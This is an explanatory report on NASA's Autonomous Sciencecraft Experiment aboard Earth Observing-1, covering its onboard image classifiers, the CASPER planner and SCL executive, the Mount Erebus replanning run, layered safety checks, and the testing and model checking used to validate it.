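# The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite

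## What the experiment was and how the software ran the satellite

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE) was artificial-intelligence software that ran on board NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite, planning its activities and issuing its commands. It searched the satellite's images for volcanic heat, floods, ice and cloud, and when it detected an event it could change the satellite's schedule to take another image without approval from the ground. A team led by Steve Chien at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California built it. Tests in orbit began in 2003, and in November 2004 ASE became the satellite's primary operations system. The case for trusting it with a working spacecraft rested on its design, tests before flight and its record in orbit.

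### The satellite and its computer

NASA launched EO-1 on 21 November 2000 to test new instruments for imaging land. It flew 705 kilometres up on a track that repeated every 16 days, and by pointing to one side it could image most places up to ten times in that period, half of them at night. ASE used data from one of the satellite's three instruments, Hyperion, an imaging spectrometer that split the light from each 30-metre square of ground into 220 narrow bands, from visible light into the infrared. Water, ice and hot rock each have a recognisable pattern across those bands.

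The EO-1 mission cost more than $100 million, according to *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005). But by January 2002 the satellite had finished its one-year primary mission and met all its original goals, which made it much easier to experiment on. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) acknowledges that the team could accept more risk than a newly launched mission would have allowed.

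The team designed ASE for TechSat-21, a mission that was to carry a radar, and moved it to EO-1 when that mission fell through. JPL worked on the transfer with NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which managed EO-1, and with Interface and Control Systems, a Florida company whose staff worked on the part of the software that issues commands. The first test flight came about 18 months after the change of satellite. The team reused 400,000 of the 437,000 lines of code in the planner and the executive. All 50,000 lines of image analysis code were new, because a spectrometer's data are very different from a radar's. The team also had to rewrite the spacecraft model, the description of activities, states, resources and limits that the software works from.

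An earlier NASA program, the Remote Agent, commanded the Deep Space 1 probe for about 48 hours in May 1999. It planned in separate batches and did no scientific analysis on board. ASE revised its plan continuously, partly in response to images the satellite had taken, and stayed in service for years.

EO-1 had little computing power even for its time. It carried two identical processors, each capable of about 8 million instructions per second (MIPS), when a desktop computer could manage 2,000 to 3,000 MIPS. One processor ran the spacecraft. ASE ran on the other, which belonged to the solid-state recorder that stored the satellite's images. ASE could use about 4 MIPS and 128 MB of memory there.

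Communication with the satellite was also limited. *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004) reports that EO-1 had roughly eight ground contacts a day, each lasting ten minutes or a little more, and that the control centre was staffed for only 12 hours a day. The software therefore had to run unmonitored for most of each day. Commands and new software went up at 2 kilobits per second. Sending the complete ASE package would have taken an estimated 30 days, but compressing it first reduced that to about five.

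### Three layers

ASE divided the work of running the satellite among three layers according to how fast each had to respond. The top layer, a planner called CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning), decided what the satellite would do and when. It took tens of minutes to produce or revise a plan. The middle layer, an executive called SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), turned each planned activity into individual commands and reacted within seconds. The bottom layer, the satellite's original flight software, carried out the commands and responded within a second. Each layer also had its own safety checks.

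Because of this split, engineers wrote the two parts differently. For CASPER they wrote a declarative model that states what each activity needs and what it changes, and the planner works out an order. For SCL they wrote scripts and rules, which suit procedures of the form "do A, then B, wait for condition C, then do D". *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, credits much of the project's success to having both approaches. People on the ground continued to maintain the orbit and manage the satellite's momentum.

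Image analysis ran alongside these layers. CASPER scheduled it like any other activity, SCL started it, and its results went back to CASPER as requests. It had the lowest priority of any task on the processor because it had no hard deadline (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Realtime Decision Making on EO-1 Using Onboard Science Analysis*).

### Finding an event in an image

The loop begins with an ordinary observation. Scientists on the ground send up a list of targets, CASPER schedules them, and Hyperion records a scene in all 220 bands onto the solid-state recorder. The processor cannot handle that much data, so ASE copies back a patch 256 pixels wide and 1,024 long, about 7.7 by 30 kilometres, in only 12 bands. The team could select any 12, but cloud detection used six, leaving six for whatever else the scene was meant to show. The data are also only partly calibrated, so infrared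 values differ from those produced by full processing on the ground.

A classifier then sorted the pixels, usually by simple rules. *Onboard Science Product Generation on the Earth Observing One Mission and Beyond* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2009) describes these rules. The thermal classifier looked for surfaces hotter than about 400 kelvin. It labelled a pixel "hot" if its brightness at three infrared wavelengths fell within set limits and rose steeply enough between 1.65 and 2.28 micrometres. Reflected sunlight fades over that range while hot rock glows more strongly, so the slope distinguishes them. Another test rejected pixels with a lone spike at 2.28 micrometres.

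The flood classifier divides the brightness in one band by the brightness in another, with two alternative ratios to handle clear and muddy water. The software then compares the counts of land and water pixels with those from a baseline image of the same place. Sherwood and colleagues found in ground tests that cloud or heavy smoke could make this method fail, which is one reason the software screens the scene for cloud first. For ice, the classifier sorts pixels into snow, water, ice and land, and a ratio such as ice / (ice + water) tracks whether a lake is freezing or thawing. In every case, ASE uses a score for the whole scene and detects an event if that score crosses a threshold.

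The thermal and flood rules were written by hand. For ice, the team tried both hand-written rules and machine learning, and *Onboard Classifiers for Science Event Detection on a Remote Sensing Spacecraft* (Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues, 2006) compared the results. To write the ice rules by hand, an expert plotted the spectra of 175 sample pixels in a spreadsheet and chose ratios and thresholds that separated the classes. The expert then tested the rules on training images and added more to fix the mistakes. The finished hand-written classifier had twenty steps.

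The main learned version was a support vector machine (SVM), a method that uses labelled examples to find the boundary with the widest gap between classes. SVMs can be slow to run, so the team used a linear SVM, the simplest kind. For each of five classes (the four above plus cloud), the classifier multiplies the pixel's values in 11 bands by that class's fixed weights and adds the results. It then compares the five totals. This takes 11 multiplications and 11 additions per class, few enough for a 4-MIPS allowance. The totals are meaningless if a band is missing, so the team had the software mark such pixels, typically about 1% of an image, as unclassified.

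Castano and colleagues trained the SVM on 50 scenes labelled by an expert and tested it on another 50, containing just over 91 million pixels. It did slightly better than the handmade classifier. Saving expert time probably mattered more than the gain in accuracy, although somebody still had to label the scenes. Both versions ran on board for more than a year, and Chien and colleagues reported in 2005 that the SVM versions were in operational use. The SVM was trained entirely on the ground, and its weights, like the thresholds, stayed fixed in orbit.

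### From a detection to a command

If the analysis finds nothing, ASE can keep the image on the satellite or delete it rather than transmit it. If the analysis finds something, the software creates a goal, such as taking another image of the same volcano at the next opportunity, and passes it to CASPER with a priority that scientists have set in advance.

To carry out a goal of that kind, CASPER has to find the next pass over the target, point the satellite, confirm that there is enough power and recorder space, fit in calibration images and prepare the instrument. One observation involves about 78 separate activities. When each activity is due, SCL breaks it into commands, checks each command and passes it to the flight software in the same form as a command from the ground. Hyperion takes the new image, and the analysis can begin again.

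### Repairing a plan

The difficult part is fitting a new observation into an already full schedule. CASPER does this by iterative repair. It keeps a complete schedule at all times, finds where it breaks constraints, and changes it until it breaks none.

Chien and colleagues illustrate the method with two observations that together need too much power. Call them A and B. The constraint is that at every moment *t* the power they draw must not exceed what the satellite can supply:

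*p*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(*t*) ≤ *P*(*t*)

Each observation satisfies this alone. With both in the schedule and overlapping, it fails for some interval, and repair goes as follows.

1. CASPER records a conflict: more power in use than available, between these two times.
2. It lists the kinds of repair that suit this type of conflict. It can delete an activity that draws power during the interval, or move one out of it.
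3. It picks a kind of repair and then fills in the details. For a deletion that means choosing A or B. For a move it also means choosing a new start time. Weighted rules of thumb guide each choice.
4. It applies the change and checks the schedule again.

The last step is needed because a repair can cause a new conflict. Moving B might solve the power problem but leave the recorder short of space an hour later. CASPER then has to treat the shortage as a new conflict with its own list of possible repairs, such as adding an activity that frees recorder space. The choice of times for an observation is also limited, because the satellite can image a place only when its orbit passes near enough.

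The procedure stops when it finds a schedule with no conflicts, even if a better one exists. CASPER's parent program on the ground could also backtrack, undoing earlier choices to try others, and optimise a plan against stated preferences. Tran and colleagues removed the backtracking code and left the optimiser unused as part of cutting the planner from 12 MB to 5 MB. The flown version might delete an observation to clear a conflict and later try to add it back. Chien and colleagues chose this simpler scheme partly to save computation and partly to make the system's behaviour more predictable.

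CASPER also continued to repair a plan while it was running. Hyperion often recorded for several seconds longer than planned and filled more of the recorder than the model had predicted. CASPER then replaced the predicted recorder use with the measured figure and, if the change broke a constraint, began repairing the plan.

A small timing difference could make CASPER delete observations unnecessarily. Suppose the plan has an instrument switching on at 10:00. SCL has to send the command slightly early to allow for delays, and the instrument comes on at 9:59. The satellite's measurements then include the extra power draw, but the plan still predicts the same draw starting at 10:00, so CASPER counts it twice. In the worst case, it predicts a power shortage later in the schedule and deletes observations to fix it, even though by 10:00 the measurements and the plan agree again and the predicted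 shortage is gone. When CASPER finds no conflicts, it is relying on its model and the latest readings, and either can be wrong.

### Why only the next few hours were planned in detail

A normal week on EO-1 included about 100 observations and 50 ground contacts. Each observation involved 78 activities, so the observations alone required about 7,800. A schedule holding all of them in detail would have needed about 224 MB of working memory, but CASPER had 32 MB. Planning time was also a problem, because each new goal can interfere with existing ones.

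The team therefore had CASPER plan at two levels. When planning the whole week, CASPER treated each observation as a single block and enforced only broad rules, such as one observation per orbit. As an observation approached, CASPER expanded its block into the full set of activities, then deleted them after the observation to free memory.

The design that Tran and colleagues described in early 2004, before it had flown, expanded the next 24 hours of the plan in detail. A year later, Chien and colleagues gave a figure of about six hours, using roughly 16 MB. A full day was probably too much because, at 224 MB for a detailed week, it would have taken 32 MB. That was the planner's entire allowance, leaving no room for the outline of the week.

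The drawback is that CASPER does not consider how observations far in the future interact at the level of individual commands. Two blocks that look compatible on Monday may conflict when CASPER expands them on Thursday, and one may then have to be rescheduled or dropped.

### Mount Erebus, 7 May 2004

The best-documented run of the loop took place at Mount Erebus, an Antarctic volcano with a lava lake at its summit. Chien and colleagues published its timetable, with times in Greenwich Mean Time.

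| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:40 | EO-1, under ASE's control, images Erebus |
| 13:50–14:18 | ASE copies part of the image from the recorder into memory |
| 14:18–14:47 | Image analysis detects heat |
| 14:47–15:03 | CASPER schedules a second image of Erebus and drops one of Stromboli |
| 15:58 | A summary of the detection reaches the ground at the first contact |
| 20:10 | EO-1 images Erebus again, on a daylight pass |

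In the Erebus run, 83 minutes passed between the first image and the revised plan. Copying and analysing the image took more than half of that time, and planning took 16 minutes. The software then waited another five hours for the satellite to come round again. A later JPL paper (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2015) gives ASE's usual time to analyse an image and respond as about an hour, so the Erebus run seems to have been fairly typical.

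The Stromboli observation in the table was a routine image of a volcano off Sicily. It was already in the schedule, but CASPER removed it to make room for Erebus. Scientists had set the priorities CASPER used, but nobody reviewed the change itself. News of the detection reached the ground 55 minutes after CASPER had finished replanning.

The team chose Erebus for the first test because it was a steady source of heat, according to *Maximizing Mission Science Return Through Use of Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Davies, Chien and colleagues. That describes what the run demonstrated better than the phrase "increased volcanic activity", which Chien and colleagues use. The lava lake was already known, so a detection was expected, and the second image showed heat again. The run is good evidence that detection, replanning and re-imaging worked together in orbit. It provides little evidence of how reliably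 ASE would detect a new eruption, or how often it would give up a useful image because of a false alarm.

The gain in speed is much more certain. Under the earlier process, it normally took 7 to 14 days to get an image to the ground and process it, and operators planned new observations 5 to 12 days ahead. A follow-up observation based on the first image therefore came 12 to 26 days later. At Erebus, the follow-up came after six and a half hours. According to NASA JPL's announcement of the result, *New Software on NASA Spacecraft Monitors Active Volcano*, scientists could take months to learn that a remote volcano was active.

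The 12 to 26 days, however, were for routine work. For an urgent target, people could rush the data to the ground, process it and change the plan by hand, which Chien and colleagues estimated took several days. ASE was still many times faster, and it didn't require the staff effort that limited rushed responses to special occasions.

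## How the design was meant to keep the satellite safe

At Mount Erebus, ASE dropped one observation for another while nobody on the ground was watching. The safety case did not depend on such choices being good. *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, defines agent safety as "ensuring the health and continued operation of the spacecraft", so a week of images showing only cloud would not have made ASE unsafe. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, treats a missed image as unfortunate but tolerable, and endangering the satellite as intolerable. NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* adds that losing EO-1 because of ASE would have been a huge setback for spacecraft autonomy generally.

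Because the definition is so narrow, engineers can turn most of it into constraints, such as a limit on how long an instrument can stay on. Tran and colleagues say they gave ASE more than one way to enforce every *known* constraint. A constraint that nobody had written down might have no safeguard, so the satellite's safety depended heavily on how the team collected the constraints.

### Building the models

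CASPER and SCL each had a spacecraft model. An error in either could make ASE miss observations or, in the extreme, send unsafe commands.

The team began with simple goals, such as calibrating an instrument, and later added observations, downlinks and pointing. For each goal, engineers read EO-1's operations documents and engineering reports to find which activities it required. They then checked the formal procedures for limits on those activities. Hyperion could stay on for no more than 19 minutes because of the heat it built up. The limit for the Advanced Land Imager (ALI), another instrument, was 60 minutes. EO-1's operators supplied spreadsheets of timing rules. The engineers also read the list of conditions that triggered the satellite's fault protection, reasoning that acceptable operations should never set it off.

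EO-1 had been flying for about three years, so the team could check the models against real operations. CASPER generated command sequences for old science requests, and the engineers compared them with the sequences the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. The engineers also matched old commands with the telemetry that followed, to see what each command changed and when. They could also play the recorded effects back into a copy of ASE on the ground. After several rounds of corrections, the model was consistent with the records.

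Studying the old sequences is a good way to find constraints that ground planners routinely obeyed. It works less well for limits they never came near, because the sequences contain little evidence of them. A planner that combines activities in new ways may be the first to reach those limits.

EO-1's engineers and operators also went through the models in tabletop reviews. Modelling errors were later the most common cause of anomalies in orbit, so Cichy and colleagues overstate the case when they write that these reviews verified that the model contained no incorrect parameters or assumptions. Chien and colleagues found models easier to validate than program code because the intended rule often appears directly in the model, where reviewers could read it. Models were also easier to correct, because the team could upload a new file and restart ASE instead of patching the program.

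### The hazard review

In a separate review, experts on each subsystem, including guidance, power, the recorder and Hyperion, studied a description of ASE and the commands it could send, then listed the ways it might endanger the satellite. For each danger, the team considered safeguards in the operating procedures, CASPER, SCL and the flight software. Tran and colleagues say the team implemented every safeguard it could "with reasonable effort".

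| Where | Instruments overheat from being left on too long | Instruments exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Check that a turn-off command follows each turn-on command within the time limit | Check which way the satellite points whenever the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plan turning on and turning off as parts of one activity, within the time limit | Plan manoeuvres only for times when the covers are closed |
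| SCL | Track how long the instrument has been on, and turn it off if the limit passes | Block manoeuvre scripts while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shut down an instrument left on too long | Put the satellite into a safe state if the covers are open and it points near the sun |

The overheating safeguards work at different times. CASPER's applies during planning, because it never plans to turn an instrument on without also planning to turn it off. If the turn-off command then fails, SCL's rule can send another. The flight software backs up both. Tran and colleagues describe it as monitoring Hyperion's temperature and starting a shutdown if the instrument gets too hot. Because it relies on temperature, it is much more independent of the other two safeguards than a third timer would be. If the team had copied the 19-minute limit wrongly into both models, CASPER and SCL might both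 have left Hyperion on too long, but the rising temperature would still have triggered the shutdown.

Operators sometimes turned off one of the four safeguards against the sun, the flight software's monitor. It would trip if EO-1 pointed towards the sun with the covers open, even in the Earth's shadow, where this is harmless. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman, in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*, report that operators therefore disabled the monitor for these manoeuvres in shadow and enabled it again afterwards. While it was off, the satellite relied on the other three safeguards and on operators remembering to turn the monitor back on.

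### Barriers outside the planner and executive

The satellite's fault protection predated ASE and treated ASE's commands like any others. It could reject a dangerous command or run a stored sequence to put the satellite into a safe state.

Hayden and colleagues describe two layers of protection for the battery. A monitor on the main processor issued a warning if the charge fell below 85%. If the charge was between 30% and 70%, the monitor ran commands that switched off equipment and put the satellite into a safe state. The power system had its own backup, which set the recorded charge to 50% if the battery voltage dropped below 25.2 volts. This forced the main monitor to act if it had not already.

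Each monitor usually checked only one measurement, and development costs limited the number of monitors. Cichy and colleagues accept that fault protection was "not foolproof". They wanted ASE to avoid hazardous commands even when they expected the flight software to catch them.

Running ASE on the recorder's processor was another precaution. If ASE crashed or used up all the computing time, the main processor could keep running the satellite. The recorder was less protected because its own software shared a processor with ASE, and overloading that processor led to a serious anomaly in orbit.

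A separate processor does nothing to stop a bad command, but all of ASE's commands had to pass through the flight software bridge, which translated SCL's messages into flight software commands. Operators could use the bridge to shut down some or all of ASE, or to block its commands while still letting telemetry in. *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, by Chien, Cichy and colleagues, describes a 2003 plan to begin this way. ASE would run on the satellite without controlling it, and people on the ground would inspect the commands it tried to send.

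The bridge gave people a simple way to take back control, but only when they could reach the satellite. Between contacts, a fault could continue for hours before anyone could close the bridge, so the satellite had to rely on automatic checks.

### What the image classifiers could do

The classifiers could not command the satellite directly. Their results could only produce goals for CASPER, which checked them against its constraints just as it checked requests from people on the ground. SCL and the flight software then checked the resulting activities and commands.

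This limited the harm a wrong classification could do. If a classifier mistook cloud for a flood, ASE might waste an observation or delete a useful image, but the false detection did not allow it to keep Hyperion on longer. The safety case therefore did not depend on the classifiers being accurate, including those the team trained by machine learning. This is probably the strongest part of the design, because accuracy on new scenes is hard to guarantee.

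This protection applied to the classifiers' results, but not to every bug in the image analysis software. That software shared a processor and memory with the planner, CASPER, and in January 2005 a fault in code for summarising science data overwrote some of CASPER's memory.

### Checks that can share a mistake

NASA JPL's report describes the three layers as providing "triple redundant safety checks". The checks give more protection if they fail for different reasons. As an illustration, suppose CASPER and SCL each miss a certain kind of bad command once in 100 times. If their misses are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. But if half of each one's misses come from a mistake that their models share, both will miss it about once in 200 times, so the second check only roughly halves the misses.

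CASPER and SCL could share errors, because the team generated many of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. If an activity in the model used a resource or needed the satellite to be in a certain state, the generated code checked that enough of the resource was available or that the satellite was in that state. The code could also make activities run in the order the model required.

The solid-state recorder, for example, could hold at most 63 files. CASPER's model included the number of new files a recording would create. The generated SCL check added that number to the files already there and blocked the recording if the total exceeded 63.

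Generating the checks kept the two models consistent, and the checks still gave some protection. CASPER relied on predictions, while SCL checked the satellite's current state using telemetry that arrived four times a second. If an earlier recording had created more files than planned, SCL could stop the next one even though CASPER's plan had looked fine. After sending a command, SCL also checked that the flight software had received it and, later, that the command had produced the expected effect.

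None of this helps if the constraint itself is wrong. Chien and colleagues give an example, apparently without noticing the problem. According to both their text and a comment in the model, an activity for calibrating Hyperion requires the instrument's cover to be open. But the line of the model that sets this condition requires the cover to be "closed", and so does the SCL check generated from it. Cichy and colleagues printed the same example in 2004, with the same mismatch.

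The papers do not establish which is right, or whether the flight software had the mismatch. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, mentions dark calibration images taken with the covers closed, but that does not establish what this activity required. Either way, the example shows the weakness of generated checks. If "closed" was wrong, SCL would have enforced the wrong condition, and comparing the two models would have revealed no disagreement.

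Other checks had a better chance of catching such a mistake. A reviewer might have noticed the comment, or old telemetry might have shown the cover in the other position. The team also tested ASE with a safety monitor developed without reference to either model. In orbit, the most independent check was the flight software, which other engineers had written and tested before ASE. But it covered only the hazards they had provided for, which might not have included an incorrect calibration.

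### One model or two

The team had chosen to work with two models that had to be kept in agreement, and it generated checks from CASPER's model partly to manage that problem. In 2006, Chien and colleagues still described the different representations as essential for expressing the many constraints on the satellite and its observations.

ASE's planner and executive used separate models. NASA's Ames Research Center was developing a system, IDEA, in which the two shared one model. Chien and colleagues concede that a single model would be easier to validate, because reviewers would have only one description to check and the planner and executive could not follow different rules. But they could find no account of IDEA being used on a real task, so they could not compare its performance with ASE's.

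Where the team generated SCL's checks from CASPER's model, it had to maintain both models but got little extra protection against a wrong constraint, because the error could carry over into the checks. Separately written checks offered more protection, though they could still contain the same error if both models were based on the same document. A stronger reason for having two models, which the team gave, is that each could express things the other could not easily express.

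### What Livingstone 2 added

In September 2004, the team uploaded another program, Livingstone 2, which Ames had developed to diagnose faults. Unlike EO-1's fault protection, it could distinguish a broken part from a broken sensor.

Livingstone 2 used a model of the satellite to predict what the sensors should report after each command. If a report did not match, it looked for faults that could explain the difference and ranked them by likelihood. In one test, the team simulated a failed sensor on ALI's cover, so that the sensor kept reporting "not fully open" after a command to open. Livingstone 2 identified two possible explanations, a failed sensor or a cover stuck partway. When another sensor later reported that the cover had closed completely, Livingstone 2 ruled out a stuck cover, leaving the failed sensor as the explanation.

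The program correctly handled 16 of 17 test scenarios in orbit, most of them with simulated faults. Over at least 143 days of operation, no real fault occurred in the parts it covered, so it was never tested on one. It also raised two false alarms because of timing problems.

The diagnostic software covered only Hyperion, ALI and the recorder. It left out power and attitude control because it could represent only distinct states, such as open and closed, and those systems vary continuously. It had access to ASE's commands but not to those from the ground or the main processor. It sent its diagnoses to the ground and did not recommend a recovery or instruct CASPER to change the plan.

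Livingstone 2 also did not check ASE itself. Tran and colleagues state that its model did not cover CASPER or SCL and that it would not have detected a fault in either. An announcement carried by SpaceNews described Livingstone 2 as "monitoring the ASE software", but the rest of the passage describes it watching how the satellite responded to ASE's commands. Diagnosing the autonomy software was still a future goal, and by 2006 JPL and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had started a program to develop software that could do it.

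## What testing and model checking showed

The ASE team used simulation to test how the software would behave in situations the ground team had never faced, because comparing its plans with old command sequences could not show this. Time and money for testing were short, so Cichy and colleagues concentrated on safety. They wanted to confirm that CASPER's plans were consistent with both its own model and SCL's, that SCL never issued a command that broke a constraint, and that the two models described the real satellite correctly.

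Most of the effort went into the models of EO-1, which were new, while CASPER and SCL were established programs. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) support that choice, writing in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that most errors in planning systems lie in the models and that engineers had few tools for checking them. The new tests did not cover the flight software.

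### Choosing the test cases

Each test case simulated seven days of operations. Some of its parameters described the satellite at the start, such as whether Hyperion's cover was closed and how many files the recorder held. Others described the week's work, such as the number of images and the times of ground contacts. Cichy and colleagues worked out how many cases they would need to try every combination, even with only two values for each parameter, one normal and one a failure:

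2<sup>36</sup> = 68,719,476,736

Each case took a few hours to run. At three hours each, one computer would take about 23 million years to run them all, not counting cases where something unexpected happened during the week.

The team instead began with one typical week and varied it, much as the Remote Agent team had done for its planner. They based this week on regularities from the model reviews. EO-1 took no more than five images before sending them down, because the recorder had no room for a sixth, and it almost always cleared the recorder straight afterwards. Before each image it turned towards the target and adjusted its reaction wheels, and afterwards it turned back to point straight down.

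For each parameter the engineers then set a normal value, a wider range that ASE should still handle, and extreme values that stood for failures. These are some of them:

| Parameter | Nominal | Off-nominal | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an image | 8 s ± 2 | ± 5 | 0 or 60 s |
| Length of a ground contact | 10 min ± 1 | ± 3 | any |
| Time in the Earth's shadow | 30 min | ± 5 | any |
| Science goals | 1 per orbit | 1–2 | more than 2 |

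The simplest tests used the typical week unchanged, so that engineers could easily trace any failure. A second set drew values at random from a bell curve around the normal value, with about 95% of draws inside the nominal and off-nominal ranges. That would put about 95% of image lengths between 3 and 13 seconds. The team also skewed some curves to produce more off-nominal and extreme values.

A third set of tests changed conditions during the run. The simulator could make an activity turn out differently from the plan. It could also change any parameter at any time, whether or not ASE had just sent a command, to imitate a fault or an event that CASPER's model did not include. Cichy and colleagues describe adding only small sudden events to their test sets.

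This was a sensible way to use limited time, but it left rare combinations thinly covered. If parameters independently take extreme values 5% of the time, a particular pair will both be extreme in only 1 case in 400, and a particular set of three in 1 case in 8,000. In the first six months of validation, the team's automated system ran a little over six years of simulated operations, or about 313 weeks. The skewed curves made such combinations more likely, but most combinations of three or more failures probably never occurred.

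### Fast computers and faithful ones

Before clearing a version for flight, the team required it to run without an identified failure for a set time that depended on the testbed.

| Testbed | Processor speed | How closely it matched EO-1 | Failure-free time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Solaris workstations | up to 2.5 GHz | Low: could test the models but not timing | 1 year |
| GESPAC single-board computers | 100–450 MHz | Moderate: ran the satellite's operating system | 1 month |
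| EO-1 flight testbeds | 12 MHz | High: ran the flight software on the same type of processor | 1 week |

The team ran the vast majority of tests on the workstations because they could run a simulated week in hours. But many faults in the code appeared only with the satellite's own operating system, compiler and processor. The team could find more of these faults on the single-board computers and flight testbeds, although those machines ran in real time.

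Good testbeds were also scarce. The EO-1 project had done most of its testing on the satellite itself before launch and had only one testbed, with little memory and poor fidelity. ASE paid several hundred thousand dollars for three better ones. The first took six months to deliver, and the last took a year to work fully. Cichy and colleagues rated the testbeds that ran flight software as high-fidelity, but Chien and colleagues later judged the new ones far below the standard of a mainstream mission such as the Mars rovers. Once, a testbed showed the processor 80% busy when it was 100% busy in orbit.

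### A monitor that knew nothing of the models

On the workstations and single-board computers, a simulator checked each activity's timing, states and resources against CASPER's model. These checks could detect when ASE had broken its own rules, but not when a rule was wrong.

The team therefore developed a separate safety monitor that used neither CASPER's model nor SCL's. It read only the commands that ASE issued and passed them to a set of state machines, one for each safety or operating constraint. A state machine tracks something's current condition and what may happen next. For example, the state machine for Hyperion's time limit could switch from "off" to "on" at the turn-on command, start a clock, and report a violation if 19 minutes passed without a turn-off command. The team treated every violation as a high-priority defect.

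Unlike SCL's generated rules, the monitor would not have copied a mistake in CASPER's model. But its constraints came from the same safety and model reviews as ASE's, so it would have lacked any limit the reviewers had overlooked. It also could not detect a fault inside the software, such as one program overwriting another's memory, until the fault led to a bad command.

The flight testbeds had another independent check, a simulator called Virtual Satellite. It covered systems and resources that neither CASPER nor SCL modelled, so it might expose a side effect that the ASE team had not thought of.

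### What a failure-free year could show

The year without a failure covered only 52 weekly cases, so it is weaker evidence than it may sound. The ASE team published no estimate of the failure rate those cases could rule out, so the calculation here is this report's own.

Suppose every simulated week has the same probability *p* of a failure, and that the weeks are independent. The probability of 52 weeks without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>52</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean year, set this equal to 5%:

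(1 − *p*)<sup>52</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/52</sup> ≈ 0.056

A clean year therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5.6% a week. This is a weak guarantee, because at that rate the chance of at least one failure in the following year would be 95%. The true rate could be far lower, but the test cannot show that. Getting the bound below 1% a week would take 299 clean weeks, or nearly six years. The team simulated six years, but this was early in validation and presumably spanned several versions of the software, so it doesn't count as one long clean run.

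The same calculation gives much weaker bounds for the better testbeds. A month is about four weekly cases, which puts the bound at 53%. A week on the flight testbeds is a single case, which puts the bound at 95% and gives almost no information about rare failures. That week was still useful because it could expose faults that happen every time, such as a program that needs more memory than the satellite has.

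Even the 6% figure applies to the satellite only if the simulated weeks resembled real ones. The workstations did not reproduce EO-1's timing, and every case was a variation on the same typical week. A fault that took more than seven days to build up might not have appeared. But a failure in these tests meant that ASE had broken a constraint, which is much less serious than losing the satellite. In orbit, the flight software's fault protection might still have stopped the bad command.

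### Why the team cut back on retesting

Chien and colleagues found the large simulations invaluable for early versions of ASE. For later versions, they write, "this exhaustive testing took significant effort (months) for little payoff". By "exhaustive" they mean the full set of simulations, which still covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

The team switched to tests aimed at whatever had changed. When they added calibration activities to the model, for example, they wrote test cases for the new or altered parts. Uploading a release took three weeks, and checking it out interrupted the satellite's normal work for days, so the team uploaded only four versions in about 18 months. Between releases, they could patch a fault or have operators work around it, but a patch could introduce new errors and a workaround gave operators more chances to make mistakes.

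"Little payoff" could mean that few faults remained, or that the simulations could not find the ones that did. Cichy and colleagues don't say how many failures the tests caught, which would have helped to decide between the two. Testing only what has changed relies on engineers knowing what a change can affect. In January 2005, new code overwrote some of the memory used by the planner, CASPER, which had seemed unrelated to that code.

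### Searching for bad plans

Other JPL researchers thought this style of testing covered too few plans. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models* (2008), Havelund, Groce and colleagues argue that sample tests can reach only a handful of the most likely or most critical situations. They imagine engineers reading about 100 plans by hand. That understates the ASE tests, which checked hundreds of simulated weeks automatically, but the basic criticism is right. The planner stops at the first acceptable plan it finds, so each test examines only one of the many plans the model allows.

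Their remedy was model checking. An engineer states a rule, and a program searches the states that a model can reach for a sequence that breaks the rule. The program prints any such sequence it finds so that the engineer can see what went wrong. If it searches every reachable state and finds none, it has proved that the model obeys the rule.

Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005), in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, had already tried this on planner models with the model checker Spin. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) describes one of their examples, in which a data buffer had room for four blocks and every plan had to include five data-producing activities. Spin found a sequence that scheduled both buffer-emptying activities at the start, when the buffer was already empty. Four data-producing activities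 then filled the buffer and left no room for the fifth.

Shrinah and Eder object that no sound planner would return this plan, because the planner's goal was to schedule all five activities. An engineer who changed the model to prevent it might rule out useful plans for no reason. They propose searching only for sequences that break the rule *p* and also reach the goal *g*. The model checker then tests this statement, in which F means "at some point":

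¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*)

The search also stops as soon as a sequence reaches the goal, since a planner would stop there too. The drawback is that each check covers only one goal, so finding no errors for one week's requests would not rule them out for the next week's.

The objection is sound for a planner that either meets its whole goal or returns nothing. It applies less well to CASPER, which could delete an observation to clear a conflict and so might well have run a plan with four observations out of five. For EO-1, Spin's sequence would have been a useful warning about lost images, though not about danger to the satellite.

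### EO-1's model in Spin

Smith's group had shown that the method could work. Havelund and colleagues, including two researchers from Smith's group, built a tool that automatically translated planner models into Spin's language. They demonstrated it on a small invented model of a planetary rover that drills a hole, charges its battery and transmits its results.

Spin first found a plan in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled anything, because the model did not require it to have data to send. Once the researchers had added that condition, Spin could find no plan that ended in a transmission. The rover started with 75 units of power and gained 25 from charging, but drilling used 70 and transmitting used 30, which left none of the 10 units that the model required to remain. Raising the starting charge to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110 fixed the problem. Checking only a few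 sample plans might have missed either error.

The EO-1 model was far larger, with about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities. The tool translated it into about 4,000 lines of input for Spin. The model's designers had worried that two activities might use the solid-state recorder at once and interfere with each other's data. The researchers had Spin count the activities using the recorder and look for any state with two at once.

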